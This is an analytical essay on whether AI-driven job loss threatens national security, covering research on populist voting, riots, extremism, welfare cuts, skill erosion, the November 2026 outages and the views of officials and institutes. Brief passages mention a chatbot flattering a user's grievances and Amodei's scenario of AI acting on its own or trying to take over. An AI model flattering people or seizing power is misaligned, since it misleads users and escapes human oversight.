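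Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, asked whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. They used each American local labour market's mix of industries to estimate its exposure to robots, and compared this with the change in the Republican vote since 2012. They used the spread of robots in Europe to isolate the part of the increase that came from the technology itself, because factories may buy robots for reasons that also affect local politics. Trump gained more where exposure had grown more. Frey and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure had not grown in the years just before the election.

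Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, and all three by fewer than 80,000 votes combined. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi made a similar calculation for Chinese imports and found that Clinton would have won the same states if import competition had grown half as fast. Both findings can be right, because anything that moved one voter in a hundred could have decided the election. Neither finding implies that most people who lost factory work changed sides.

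*Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), by Autor and his co-authors, covers elections from 2000 to 2016. Places that faced more Chinese competition became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress. Conservative Republicans gained in majority-white counties and liberal Democrats gained in majority-minority counties, while moderate Democrats lost ground in both. The researchers call their evidence strong but not definitive.

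In *We Were the Robots* (2019), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found a comparable pattern in Europe. Using election results and surveys from 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016, they found that robot adoption increased support for nationalist and radical-right parties. People more exposed to robots were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics.

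All this is ordinary politics. A country where voters throw out governments and workers win disputes with their employers is not unstable. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts a similar response to AI, with people who lose their livelihoods putting so much pressure on politicians that AI becomes the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election. State legislators had already introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025. Workers can also act through unions. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, describes an arbitration case in which journalists forced the owner of Politico to shut down two AI tools that had published error-strewn reports.

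Backlash can itself endanger the state, though, if voters elect people who abolish elections. German unemployment reached around 30% in 1932, and Hitler took power the next January. King and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, found that the people the Depression hurt most did not vote as a bloc. The unemployed tended to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis did well among people who were poor but still working, such as shopkeepers and small farmers. Germans voted on the economy much as people do elsewhere, but with catastrophic results. Germany also had a new and weak democracy, private armies in the streets and a recent defeat in war, so it is a poor guide to what 10% unemployment would do to the United States, but it does show that a danger to the state can come through elections.

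### Fear of losing work to AI

Robots and imports had already displaced workers when these voters went to the polls, whereas most people have so far only heard that AI might. The prospect of job loss may be enough to affect their politics. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) followed individuals in three European countries as routine jobs disappeared. Support for conservative and right-wing populist parties came mainly from workers who still had such jobs and felt their status slipping, rather than from those in acute hardship. The Soufan Center (2025), which studies security threats, similarly suggests that beliefs about AI's effect on employment may matter more than its real effect, and could themselves become a cause of violence.

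A team including Armin Granulo and Christoph Fuchs tested whether believing that AI will replace workers affects trust in democracy. In survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries, those who held this belief were less satisfied with democracy. People who already distrust the system may also expect the worst from AI, so the survey alone cannot show which came first. The researchers therefore ran experiments in Britain and the United States, in which some participants read that AI would replace human labour and others read that it would create work. Those who read about replacement trusted democracy less and were less willing to take part in political decisions about the technology. This resembles the political withdrawal of the unemployed in Marienthal more than it resembles rioting. The experiments measured attitudes just after participants had read a short text, and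 the effects may fade.

In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang (2019) told American workers about the present and future effects of automation. The workers came to see automation as a threat to American jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Zhang suggests that workers may support populists because they blame immigrants and foreign competitors for job losses caused by automation.

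*Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that discontented people are more likely to mobilise if they can hold somebody specific responsible. With AI, there is often nobody obvious to blame. When a factory moves abroad, workers know which company made the decision and when, but a graduate who gets no reply to her application can't tell whether the reason was AI, high interest rates or a better candidate. The article argues that people may then turn on whoever represents AI most visibly, such as a chief executive or a councillor who approved a data centre. They might equally give up or blame themselves. *Beyond Misuse* does not test its theory.

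### From anger to unrest

Machines have caused riots before. English farm labourers used to earn much of their winter income by threshing grain by hand, until farmers bought machines to do it. In the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32, labourers smashed the machines and burned barns. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) found more riots where farmers had adopted threshing machines. Farmers might have bought machines where relations with labourers were already bad, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil that made some parishes better suited to wheat, and therefore to the machines, and still found the effect. Rioting was less common where labourers could find other work and more common where enclosure of common land had already made them poor.

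These riots are probably the clearest evidence that labour-saving technology can cause violence. But the rioters had no vote and no legal union with any power, and they were losing the income that fed them through the winter. Laid-off analysts today have many ways to protest besides rioting.

The best-known evidence for modern states is about budget cuts. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth counted riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 25 European countries from 1919 to 2008. A country had about 1.5 of these events a year when its government was increasing spending, and more than 3 when the government cut spending by 5% of GDP or more. Governments often cut spending in recessions, but Ponticelli and Voth concluded that the downturn was not the main reason for the unrest. Tax increases had little effect. Peaceful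 demonstrations and assassinations each count as one event, so twice as many events does not mean twice as much violence.

If people react more strongly to losing state support than to a weak economy, mass unemployment might cause little unrest as long as benefits continue. Unrest would be more likely if AI reduced tax revenue from wages and the government responded by cutting benefits when more people needed them.

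In autumn 2025, protests led by Generation Z forced out Nepal's prime minister and ended with the army taking power in Madagascar. Demonstrators in Kathmandu also burned a data centre, which cut internet access across the country, although it was not an AI facility. The Soufan Center lists high unemployment among the causes of the protests, along with corruption and inequality. The immediate triggers were a social media ban in Nepal and water and electricity cuts in Madagascar. Unemployment seems to have added to the anger without being enough to start the protests. Both states were also much weaker than those where AI is spreading fastest.

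### Extremist crime and terrorism

Falk, Kuhn and Zweimüller (2011), in *Unemployment and Right-Wing Extremist Crime*, used monthly police records for each German state from 1996 to 1999. States with higher unemployment had more right-wing extremist crime, and unemployment accounted for most of the large difference in such crime between eastern and western Germany. The link was much stronger for non-violent offences, such as displaying Nazi symbols, than for violent ones. State-level figures don't show whether the offenders had lost jobs themselves, and unemployment may have made an area more tolerant of extremists who were in work.

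A simple link between job loss and violence fits terrorism less well. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, Krueger and Malečková (2003) compared 129 dead Hezbollah fighters with other Lebanese people. About 28% of the fighters came from poor families, against 33% of the population, and 47% had at least a secondary education, against 38%. In a 2001 poll of Palestinians, unemployed people were somewhat less likely than students or professionals to support armed attacks on Israelis. They concluded that poverty and lack of education have little direct connection with terrorism.

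Their findings do not rule out a role for unemployment, because Hezbollah could choose its recruits and may have rejected poor and uneducated volunteers. Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2012) examined every Palestinian suicide attacker from 2000 to 2006 and found that high unemployment let organisations recruit better educated and more experienced people, who attacked more important targets. A shortage of jobs for graduates might therefore make terrorism more effective without making it more common. But this would require an organisation able to recruit those graduates, and none exists among opponents of AI.

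### Would graduates react like factory workers?

Most of the voting studies are about middle-aged people in factory towns, while AI seems to be affecting young people looking for office work. Factory closures hit whole communities at once and can change which party wins a congressional district. Garekar notes that AI job losses are more spread out. A thousand graduates who settle for worse jobs across fifty cities may be as disappointed as a thousand laid-off steelworkers, but they are unlikely to decide any single election.

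New office technology has so far tended to make educated workers more content. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022), in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, studied British workers between 1997 and 2017 and found that digital technology raised the pay of those with middle and high levels of education. These workers became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives and the party in power. AI could remove this source of stability if it leaves some of these same workers worse off. Young graduates in many countries lean left, and Autor and colleagues' results suggest that an economic shock tends to strengthen a group's existing politics. A graduate backlash might therefore favour the radical left more than the radical right.

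Graduates may also be quicker to protest. Campante and Chor (2012), in *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, found that Arab countries had rapidly expanded schooling before 2011 while jobs for educated people remained scarce. Across many countries, people who earned less than their education would predict were more likely to join protests. Researchers call the gap between what people expected and what they got "relative deprivation", and it may also explain some terrorism. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Gambetta and Hertog found that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamists in the Muslim world, except in Saudi Arabia, where engineers had little trouble finding work. But they also thought personality was part of the explanation.

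If relative deprivation drives unrest, the unemployment rate is the wrong measure of the risk, because a law graduate working in a shop may be angrier than a laid-off shop worker. Low graduate unemployment in the United States is therefore only partly reassuring. However, unlike American graduates, the Arab graduates of 2011 lived under governments they could not vote out, and many had waited years for any job.

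### What welfare systems change

Unemployment benefits can prevent job loss from leading to crime. Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2022) matched the records of Brazilian workers to criminal cases and found that people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs became 23% more likely to commit a crime. Young and recently hired workers accounted for the whole increase. The researchers then compared people who only just qualified for unemployment benefits with people who only just missed out. This design is strong because the two groups differed in little except the benefits. Benefits removed the increase in crime completely, but it returned as soon as payments stopped. However, these were mostly ordinary crimes, not political ones, and Brazil has far more crime than most rich countries.

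Cutting welfare support can also change how people vote. In *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, Fetzer (2019) found that people and areas more exposed to British welfare cuts after 2010 shifted more towards the UK Independence Party. He suggests that Britain might have voted to stay in the European Union without the cuts, but the vote was close, so this needs the same caution as the American result.

This protection is weakest for young people who never get a first job. In the United States, graduates who have never been hired usually can't claim benefits because they have no past earnings. If AI mainly reduces hiring, the existing system will not cover many of the people affected, who belong to the age group in which the Brazilian researchers found the increase in crime.

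### The counterterrorism argument

*When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization*, a 2026 opinion piece in HSToday, a magazine for American homeland-security professionals, makes the most direct case that AI job loss could lead to terrorism. Its author, Michael Varga, a former counterintelligence agent and police officer, imagines a 23-year-old with a business degree, $47,000 in student loans and more than 200 unanswered job applications, who has moved back into his childhood bedroom. Varga says this man isn't dangerous, but that there will soon be millions like him.

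Varga argues that relative deprivation predicts violence, while poverty alone does not. A displaced graduate might go online and find an anti-AI movement that explains his failure as a betrayal by named companies and executives. Or he might blame immigrants or the government, and develop his grievance in private conversations with a chatbot that agrees with him too readily. Hostile states could encourage him, since most people abroad see AI as an American technology. Varga wants counterterrorism agencies to treat AI job losses as a warning sign and to watch for violence on the fringes of the anti-AI movement. He also wants AI companies to work with threat-assessment specialists to detect users whose conversations are moving towards violence.

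Varga names no studies, but research on graduates and protest partly supports his point about relative deprivation. That research supports a link with protest much more strongly than a link with terrorism. His prediction of millions of jobless graduates depends on forecasts that have not come true so far. He also has a commercial interest, because he developed a product for detecting threats in people's conversations with AI.

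His main evidence is the attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the house in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Moreno-Gama was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

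The public evidence suggests that Moreno-Gama was motivated by fear of human extinction. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the document discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". He had said much the same in a January podcast interview with Longview Investigations. He had become worried by watching videos of people warning that AI could end humanity, and had told a reporter that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of murdering a health-insurance executive. When the podcast interviewer asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said that one person would not make much difference.

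Nothing in the public record suggests that job loss played any part in the attack. *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Moreno-Gama was attending community college and working part-time at a pizzeria. He therefore had no degree and no career to lose to AI. Longview's account of the interview mentions the anger of young people who can't find work, but this is the presenter's own comment on the wider backlash. His lawyer offers a different explanation, that he was suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). A trial may reveal more, but for now the case is evidence that fear of AI can lead to violence, not that unemployment can.

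Varga also writes that someone attacked Altman's home again days later, with gunfire. Police arrested two people over possible shots in the neighbourhood, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident was unrelated to Altman. Police released both without charges, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman House Attack Case*.

Other recent violence has mostly been about data centres. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". By September, Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, were reporting threats against local officials across the country. Residents usually object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, but in online discussions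 about data centres, the Soufan Center often found calls to destroy them before they destroyed people's livelihoods. These calls are the nearest thing to direct evidence for Varga's argument, though very few people who write such things act on them.

AI companies may be adding to the danger. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports a concern that people grow desperate when they hear that AI is both disruptive and inevitable. HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* makes a related point about company leaders who speak publicly of mass unemployment and extinction. This risk is a good reason not to present job losses as something nobody can influence, though it doesn't justify hiding an honest forecast.

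Even if Varga is right that unemployment will produce some terrorists, knowing who is unemployed would be of little help in finding them. Suppose 12 million Americans were out of work and 12 of them were planning attacks, which would be a serious problem for the police. A method that identified all 12 but wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would produce about 120,000 false alarms. Investigators would do better to look for threats, weapons and lists of targets, as Varga also recommends.

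Varga insists that most anti-AI activism is lawful and that agencies should not treat it as extremism, but police have not always kept to that distinction. For *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a law-enforcement document showing that police scan social media for posts opposing data centres. *Beyond Misuse* warns that treating opposition to AI as a security threat will probably make violence more likely, because people with real grievances turn to violence when they believe nobody will listen. Workers who fear that complaining about losing their jobs will put them in a police file have fewer peaceful ways to object.

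## Can replacing workers leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and system failures?

Job loss could also weaken a country even if it makes nobody angry. If AI takes over the work through which people used to learn their trade, too few people may be able to step in when the AI fails. This could happen without mass unemployment or even layoffs, and the argument is strongest if AI turns out to be less reliable than employers expected.

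*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how the problem could develop inside firms. AI produces work that looks as good as an employee's, so managers conclude that they no longer need the employee's skill. They hire fewer beginners, run smaller teams and rely more on outside suppliers of AI. Later, experienced staff spend more of their time checking AI's work, people retire and take undocumented knowledge with them, and few juniors are learning to replace them. Hardly anyone notices while everything works normally, but when something unfamiliar goes wrong, the firm needs people who know why its systems behave as they do.

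Lost expertise is hard to replace because the shortage appears years after hiring stops, and new recruits take years to train. Suppose a power company has 100 experienced control engineers, loses 5% of them a year, and takes five years to train a beginner. If it stops hiring beginners today, it will still have 100 experienced engineers in five years, because people already in training will replace those who leave. After ten years it will have 77. If it then starts hiring again, the first recruits will finish training in year 15, when only 60 of the earlier engineers will remain. If AI allows 50 engineers to run the network, the company will seem well staffed the whole time. It will discover the shortage only if an attack or outage disables the AI and it needs 100 engineers again.

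Countries have largely lost some skills, such as weaving cloth by hand, without becoming less safe. The argument that replacing workers leaves a country more exposed applies to work that cannot wait, where AI could fail for long enough to matter and nothing else could take over. A hospital that lost one AI supplier might switch to another within hours, but not if the failure had also cut off its network.

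Rohde's paper reviews existing research, mostly on software development, and has no new data. One of its main sources is a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. Experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19% longer with AI, but believed it had made them faster. Much better models have since replaced the ones in the trial, so the 19% is a poor guide to today's tools. The programmers' mistake is still relevant, because managers who cut staff may be relying on similar impressions. Better AI might not remove the risk, since people get less practice when AI rarely needs their help.

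### Radiologists and COBOL programmers

Price (2026), of the American policy research organisation RAND, makes a similar argument about the whole country in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*. Price thinks predictions of mass unemployment from AI are premature, but worries that people will act on them. Students may not spend years and thousands of dollars learning a skill that no longer seems to lead to a stable career, and employers and governments may let training programmes collapse because they expect AI to take over soon. Either could leave a country short of essential workers before AI can do their jobs, so Price wants a reserve of trained workers.

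Price's first example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Ten years later, Price writes, the advice looks premature. Training a radiologist takes about a decade from the start of medical school, so a country that had followed Hinton's advice would now have a shortage it could not fix quickly.

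But hospitals kept training radiologists. The example shows that a leading expert can badly misjudge how soon AI will replace a profession, not that such a mistake has ever left a country without enough trained people. One wrong forecast is also weak evidence about forecasts in general, and most have underestimated AI progress.

Price's other example is an actual shortage of COBOL programmers. Many government systems still depend on COBOL, a programming language older than the internet. Introductory courses rarely teach it because people have considered it obsolete for decades. When the pandemic began in 2020 and, by Price's figure, 24 million American workers lost their jobs, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep their unemployment benefit systems running.

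This is better evidence for his argument, because the country still needed a skill that had become scarce, and a crisis made the shortage urgent. The systems at risk also paid people who had just lost their jobs. In Brazil, such payments prevented the rise in crime that otherwise followed layoffs, so a country that suddenly lost many jobs to AI would need these systems to work.

However, AI did not cause the shortage of COBOL programmers. Few young people learned the old language, and governments put off replacing the programs written in it. The states could have avoided the problem by modernising their systems, without training more COBOL programmers. They were also able to find retired people who remembered the work, which would be harder decades after training had stopped. Today's AI models can read and write COBOL, so they could have eased this shortage, as long as they were working.

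### Is AI making the shortage of cyber defenders worse?

Many people start a career in cyber security by deciding which automatic alerts deserve attention. AI can do much of this work. In a 2025 survey by ISC2, a professional association for cyber security, 52% of respondents thought AI would reduce the need for entry-level staff, while 31% expected it to create new kinds of junior work. In the association's larger workforce survey that year, 59% said their teams had critical or significant skills shortages, up from 44% in 2024.

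Employers may therefore be cutting the jobs in which people learn security when they are already short of trained security staff. But both surveys recorded opinions rather than hiring data, and ISC2 sells professional certificates, so it benefits when employers worry about skills.

AI has made some security work much faster, and this has created more work elsewhere. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 security flaws in November and that Apple fixed more than 300 in a single release in October. Goldstein expects these numbers to rise as AI models search for more flaws. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the fixes, any of which could break something.

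Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, was once Chicago's chief information officer. His team used to wait before installing a new fix, so that other organisations would discover any problems first. He thinks defenders can no longer wait, because attackers with AI can exploit a known flaw too quickly. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Arun Sundararajan of New York University, who says that methods for detecting flaws have improved dramatically, but methods for correcting them have not sped up equally.

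For now, AI is probably making the shortage of experienced defenders worse, even if it reduces the need for beginners. Someone who knows a particular hospital's or bank's systems has to judge whether a fix is safe for them. The shortage could shrink if AI became reliable at testing and installing fixes. Goldstein still wants a person who understands the system to approve every change, but in the long run firms will have such people only if they train them.

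### Dismissed staff and insider threats

An insider threat is someone who uses legitimate access to a system, or knowledge gained from it, to cause harm. People who lose technical jobs might do this out of anger or for money, and there are documented cases of people acting out of anger. In 2025 an American court sentenced Davis Lu, a software developer in Ohio, to four years in prison for sabotaging his employer's network. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities, he planted code that would lock out other users if the company ever disabled his account. The company disabled it in 2019, and the code affected thousands of people.

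In December 2025 the Justice Department charged two brothers in Virginia over an attack on a company that stored data for federal agencies. According to prosecutors, the company had fired both men that February, and within minutes they set out to harm it. One of them allegedly deleted about 96 government databases and asked an AI tool how to clear the records of what he had done.

AI had not replaced any of these three men. Their cases show that an angry technician can do a lot of damage, but not that AI layoffs will produce many such people. An employer can remove most of the danger by cutting off a worker's access before telling them they have lost their job. This would not have been enough to stop Lu, who had planted his code long before he left, so employers also need to check what their staff install.

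Recruitment by foreign spies is harder to prevent because former employees take their knowledge with them. In April 2025, during large cuts to the federal workforce, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, were posing as consultants and headhunters to approach current and former government employees online. Someone who lost a government job to AI would be vulnerable to the same approach and might need the money.

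Most programmers, however, know nothing that a foreign service would pay for. If AI mainly reduces hiring, many of the people affected will never have had an employer's passwords or secrets. Some might sell their skills to criminal hackers, but that is ordinary crime rather than an insider threat.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large computer systems in the United States failed within about a week in November 2026, and many people suspected a cyberattack. The table lists the main failures and the causes the organisations gave, mostly as reported in Hanson's *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (2026).

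| Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and other services, for most of a day | A defect in a fix from July, a surge of traffic, and nearly 14% of capacity already offline |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Systems at 17 of 22 centres that control planes between airports | Work on a new router in Arkansas |
| JPMorgan Chase | Online banking, with delays at other large banks | A software bug |
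| National Security Agency | Its classified internal network | Routine maintenance |
| Apple | Several online services | An internal update |

The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that these were separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated attack. Large failures can also coincide by chance when small ones are common. Goldstein cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm KPMG in which 40% of American technology leaders reported weekly disruptions caused by weaknesses in their basic systems.

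Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blames the outages on enthusiasm for AI. He argues that executives are cutting staff and relying on AI-written code, and that engineers are losing their skills for lack of practice. Allen, an engineer himself, admits to having approved code he should have checked more thoroughly. His account of how engineers lose their skills is believable, but the causes in the table don't show that this led to these failures.

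Microsoft denied that AI tools had caused its outage. It has an interest in saying so because it sells such tools, but its report is detailed. A fix that it installed in July contained a defect that went unnoticed for months, partly because the company had tested mainly on weaker hardware. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, believes the denials. He thinks that because people designed, wrote and tested the failed systems in the traditional way, firms that let AI write code faster than anyone can review it should expect worse failures.

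Senator Warner blamed the outages on a rush to repair flaws that AI is exposing. That explanation would link them to AI through hacking rather than job cuts, but it does not fit the two best-documented failures well. Microsoft's defect was months old, and the FAA was replacing outdated copper wire with fibre-optic cable. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the outages.

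The FAA's failure had the most visible effects. On 13 November it stopped all departures in the country and kept planes on the ground for more than four hours, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026). Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights afterwards, though not all because of the stoppage. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) traces the trouble to 21 October, when a technician from the contractor L3Harris first tried to install new equipment in Arkansas. The FAA and L3Harris still disagree about the details. Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026) reports that the agency's head said the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line. The contractor blamed incompatible routers. The FAA has since paused installations and switched off the function involved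 on more than 60 other routers.

These outages show how much the country depends on a few networks, but they barely test the argument about lost skills. Ordinary software and network equipment failed, not AI that had replaced workers, and none of the official explanations includes a shortage of skilled staff. The ground stop suggests that keeping workers is not always enough, since the FAA still had its air traffic controllers but could not safely let planes take off without reliable communications.

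Better evidence would be an outage that lasted longer because the people who understood the system had left and nobody had replaced them. To establish that, an investigator would have to ask about staffing as well as software, and so far organisations have mostly investigated their own outages. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board used to examine major cyber incidents, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, saying it wanted to cut costs, and the board has had none since. It had never completed a review of an accidental outage, so it might not have examined these failures anyway.

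## Who describes AI job loss as a security risk, and who disagrees?

Almost nobody in a prominent position says outright that AI job loss threatens national security and that security agencies should deal with it. Varga comes closest with his counterterrorism argument, but he is not a serving official. Politicians, company leaders and institutes that mention jobs and security together usually make a narrower claim. Some claim nearly the opposite, that the country will be in danger if it uses too little AI or has too few workers.

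### Rubio and Amodei

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, made the most direct statement by a senior official. On 2 June 2026 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that AI would affect white-collar jobs and called this "a political issue that, over time, could destabilise societies all over the world", according to IBTimes UK's *Marco Rubio Warns AI Destruction of White-Collar Careers* (2026). He added that "we have to start thinking about AI in those terms, as well".

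Rubio was therefore claiming that job loss can endanger public order as well as hurt workers. He did not explain how, or propose a way to prevent it, though he noted that displaced workers would need new skills and new jobs. His phrase "all over the world" suggests that he was thinking partly of other countries, as a secretary of state would. AI might pose a greater risk to an ally with weak finances and many call centres than to the United States.

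The rest of Rubio's remarks on AI concerned China. He thought that the United States was ahead but could lose its lead, and he pointed to Pax Silica, a coalition of friendly countries that the State Department set up to secure supplies of computer chips and critical minerals. The department plans to put $250 million into a fund for it. Rubio had no similar programme or budget for job losses. IBTimes UK describes his testimony as linking the AI race with the disruption it may cause at home. Any such link would be awkward for him, because American firms that adopt AI faster to stay ahead of China may also cut jobs faster.

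In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei presented job loss as an issue for a national security adviser to consider. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he asked readers to imagine holding that post in a major state when a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared in about 2027. The country represents the AI models that could soon be running in data centres. Amodei thought the country might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*.

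Amodei then listed five kinds of danger. Quartz gives the first four as AI acting on its own, misuse by individuals, misuse by states, and economic disruption. The fifth covers the indirect effects of very fast technological change. Mass unemployment comes under economic disruption, but Amodei uses the term "national security threat" for the whole imaginary country, which could also try to take over the world. When he reaches the economy, he asks what would happen if the country posed no security threat and traded peacefully with everyone else. Job loss is therefore on the adviser's list as a danger that would remain without the security threats.

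Amodei also treated job loss separately from the security threats in his June essay. Quartz describes the January essay as partly a sales pitch, because Amodei was warning about a technology his own company was racing to sell. A forecast of mass unemployment may alarm voters, but it also implies to employers that the product can do their employees' work.

### Security as a reason to adopt AI

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American institute that studies how technology affects national security and competition with other countries, might seem the organisation most likely to call job loss a security threat. SCSP and NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most advanced AI runs on, jointly run a task force on AI and work. Its four co-chairs are Senator Warner, Republican Senator Mike Rounds, SCSP's president, and one of NVIDIA's founders. Its members include Erik Brynjolfsson,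 who led the payroll study of young workers, and an OpenAI policy executive.

The task force published its preliminary findings in May 2026 as SCSP's *AI and the Future of Work*. The task force treats national security as a reason to use more AI, and argues that the danger comes from too little automation. It writes that leadership in developing and adopting AI will influence everything from industrial productivity to national security, and that a country that fails to adopt AI could lose its competitive advantage.

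The task force applies the same reasoning to inequality. It accepts that the gains from AI could go mainly to large firms and a few cities, and that people who lose their jobs may need years to recover. But it says this is no reason to slow adoption, because giving up the productivity gains would also do harm, "particularly in the context of national competitiveness". The task force comes closest to Rubio's warning when it says that a country cannot build lasting competitiveness or social cohesion if many workers feel that progress is something done to them, but it does not mention unrest or violence.

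SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the task force's final report of December 2026, takes the same position. The first of its ten findings lists national security among several things that AI is reshaping. The third finding is that AI has not caused mass unemployment, although some groups may still be suffering. To learn more, the task force wants a new data partnership under the Department of Labor rather than an intelligence agency.

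Two of the organisations involved, NVIDIA and OpenAI, make money when firms adopt AI. The argument may still be right, since a country whose rivals had much better AI could well be in danger. But it is stronger for some uses of AI, such as finding flaws in the software of a power grid, which makes the country safer directly. Most of the jobs in question are more like those of insurance claims clerks, and replacing them with AI helps only indirectly, by making the economy a little richer and so better able to pay for defence.

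Rounds treats cyber threats and job losses from AI as matters for different parts of government. He chairs the Senate's subcommittee on cybersecurity, and he and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, about AI safety and the growing cyber threat from AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Clayton also chairs a White House task force on superintelligence. The task force that Rounds co-chairs would have labour statisticians monitor job losses.

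SCSP recalls that Americans also feared mass job losses from automation in the early 1960s. In 1964 President Johnson signed a law creating a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. The law treated automation as an economic and social question, even though it would have been easy to present it as a matter of national survival at the height of the Cold War.

### A shortage of workers as the threat

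The bank JPMorganChase has also used the phrase "national security threat" about the labour market, but its concern is a shortage of workers rather than job loss. *Working to Win* (2025), from the bank's Center for Geopolitics, argues that the United States has too few skilled workers to build what it needs to defend itself. Arms production is slowing because manufacturers cannot find enough machinists, welders, systems engineers and cyber specialists. The number of active apprenticeships would have to rise by 44% just to meet near-term demand for workers on the electricity grid. Advanced manufacturing may need 3.8 million more workers by 2033, and almost half of those jobs could stay empty.

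The bank has its own reasons to stress the problem. Two months earlier it had announced a ten-year plan to support $1.5 trillion of financing and investment in industries it considers important to national security, and those industries need staff. Even so, the shortage threatens security more directly than job loss does. A lack of welders delays the navy's submarines, while unemployment among analysts harms the state only if it leads to something else, such as unrest.

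SCSP cites one projection that 2.1 million skilled-trades jobs will be unfilled by 2030, and another that the United States will have 7 to 11 million more college-educated people than it needs by 2034. Losing office jobs to AI could help national security if the displaced workers moved into the trades, but a 45-year-old analyst in Chicago is unlikely to become a welder in a Connecticut shipyard. AI could also make the shortage worse, if Price is right that students will avoid long training for jobs they expect to disappear.

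JPMorganChase calls the shortage a national security threat and, in the same passage, "addressable". Calling something a security threat may not commit anyone to much, since training more electricians does not require emergency powers.

### Serious harm without the security label

Others think AI job loss is a grave and neglected danger but do not present it as a security matter. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, made this case early on in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. In *AI Will Displace American Workers* (Frazier, 2024), he coined "j-risk", short for job risk, to set beside "x-risk", the danger that AI could destroy humanity. He was surprised that the government's standards institute left job loss out of its list of 12 risks from generative AI.

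Frazier compared AI job loss to globalisation rather than war. Political leaders promised that trade would make everyone richer, but did too little for the places that lost out. Galesburg, Illinois, lost a Maytag factory in the early 2000s, and median household income there fell by 27% between 1999 and 2013. To avoid repeating this with AI, he wanted better labour statistics and faster financial help for people who lose their jobs.

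His one argument that touches on security is that preparing for job loss would leave the country better able to cope with other AI disasters. A system that can quickly send money to laid-off workers, he writes, could do the same if an AI-designed biological weapon shut down the economy. This is sensible, and it doesn't depend on unemployment being dangerous to the state. His evidence that AI was already displacing workers was weaker. It came mainly from the video-game industry, which had laid off more than 10,000 people in 2023, and he admitted that nobody could tell how many of those layoffs were due to AI.

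People who forecast very large job losses do not always describe them as a security risk. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The title describes a conflict between workers and the owners of technology companies, rather than between the state and its enemies.

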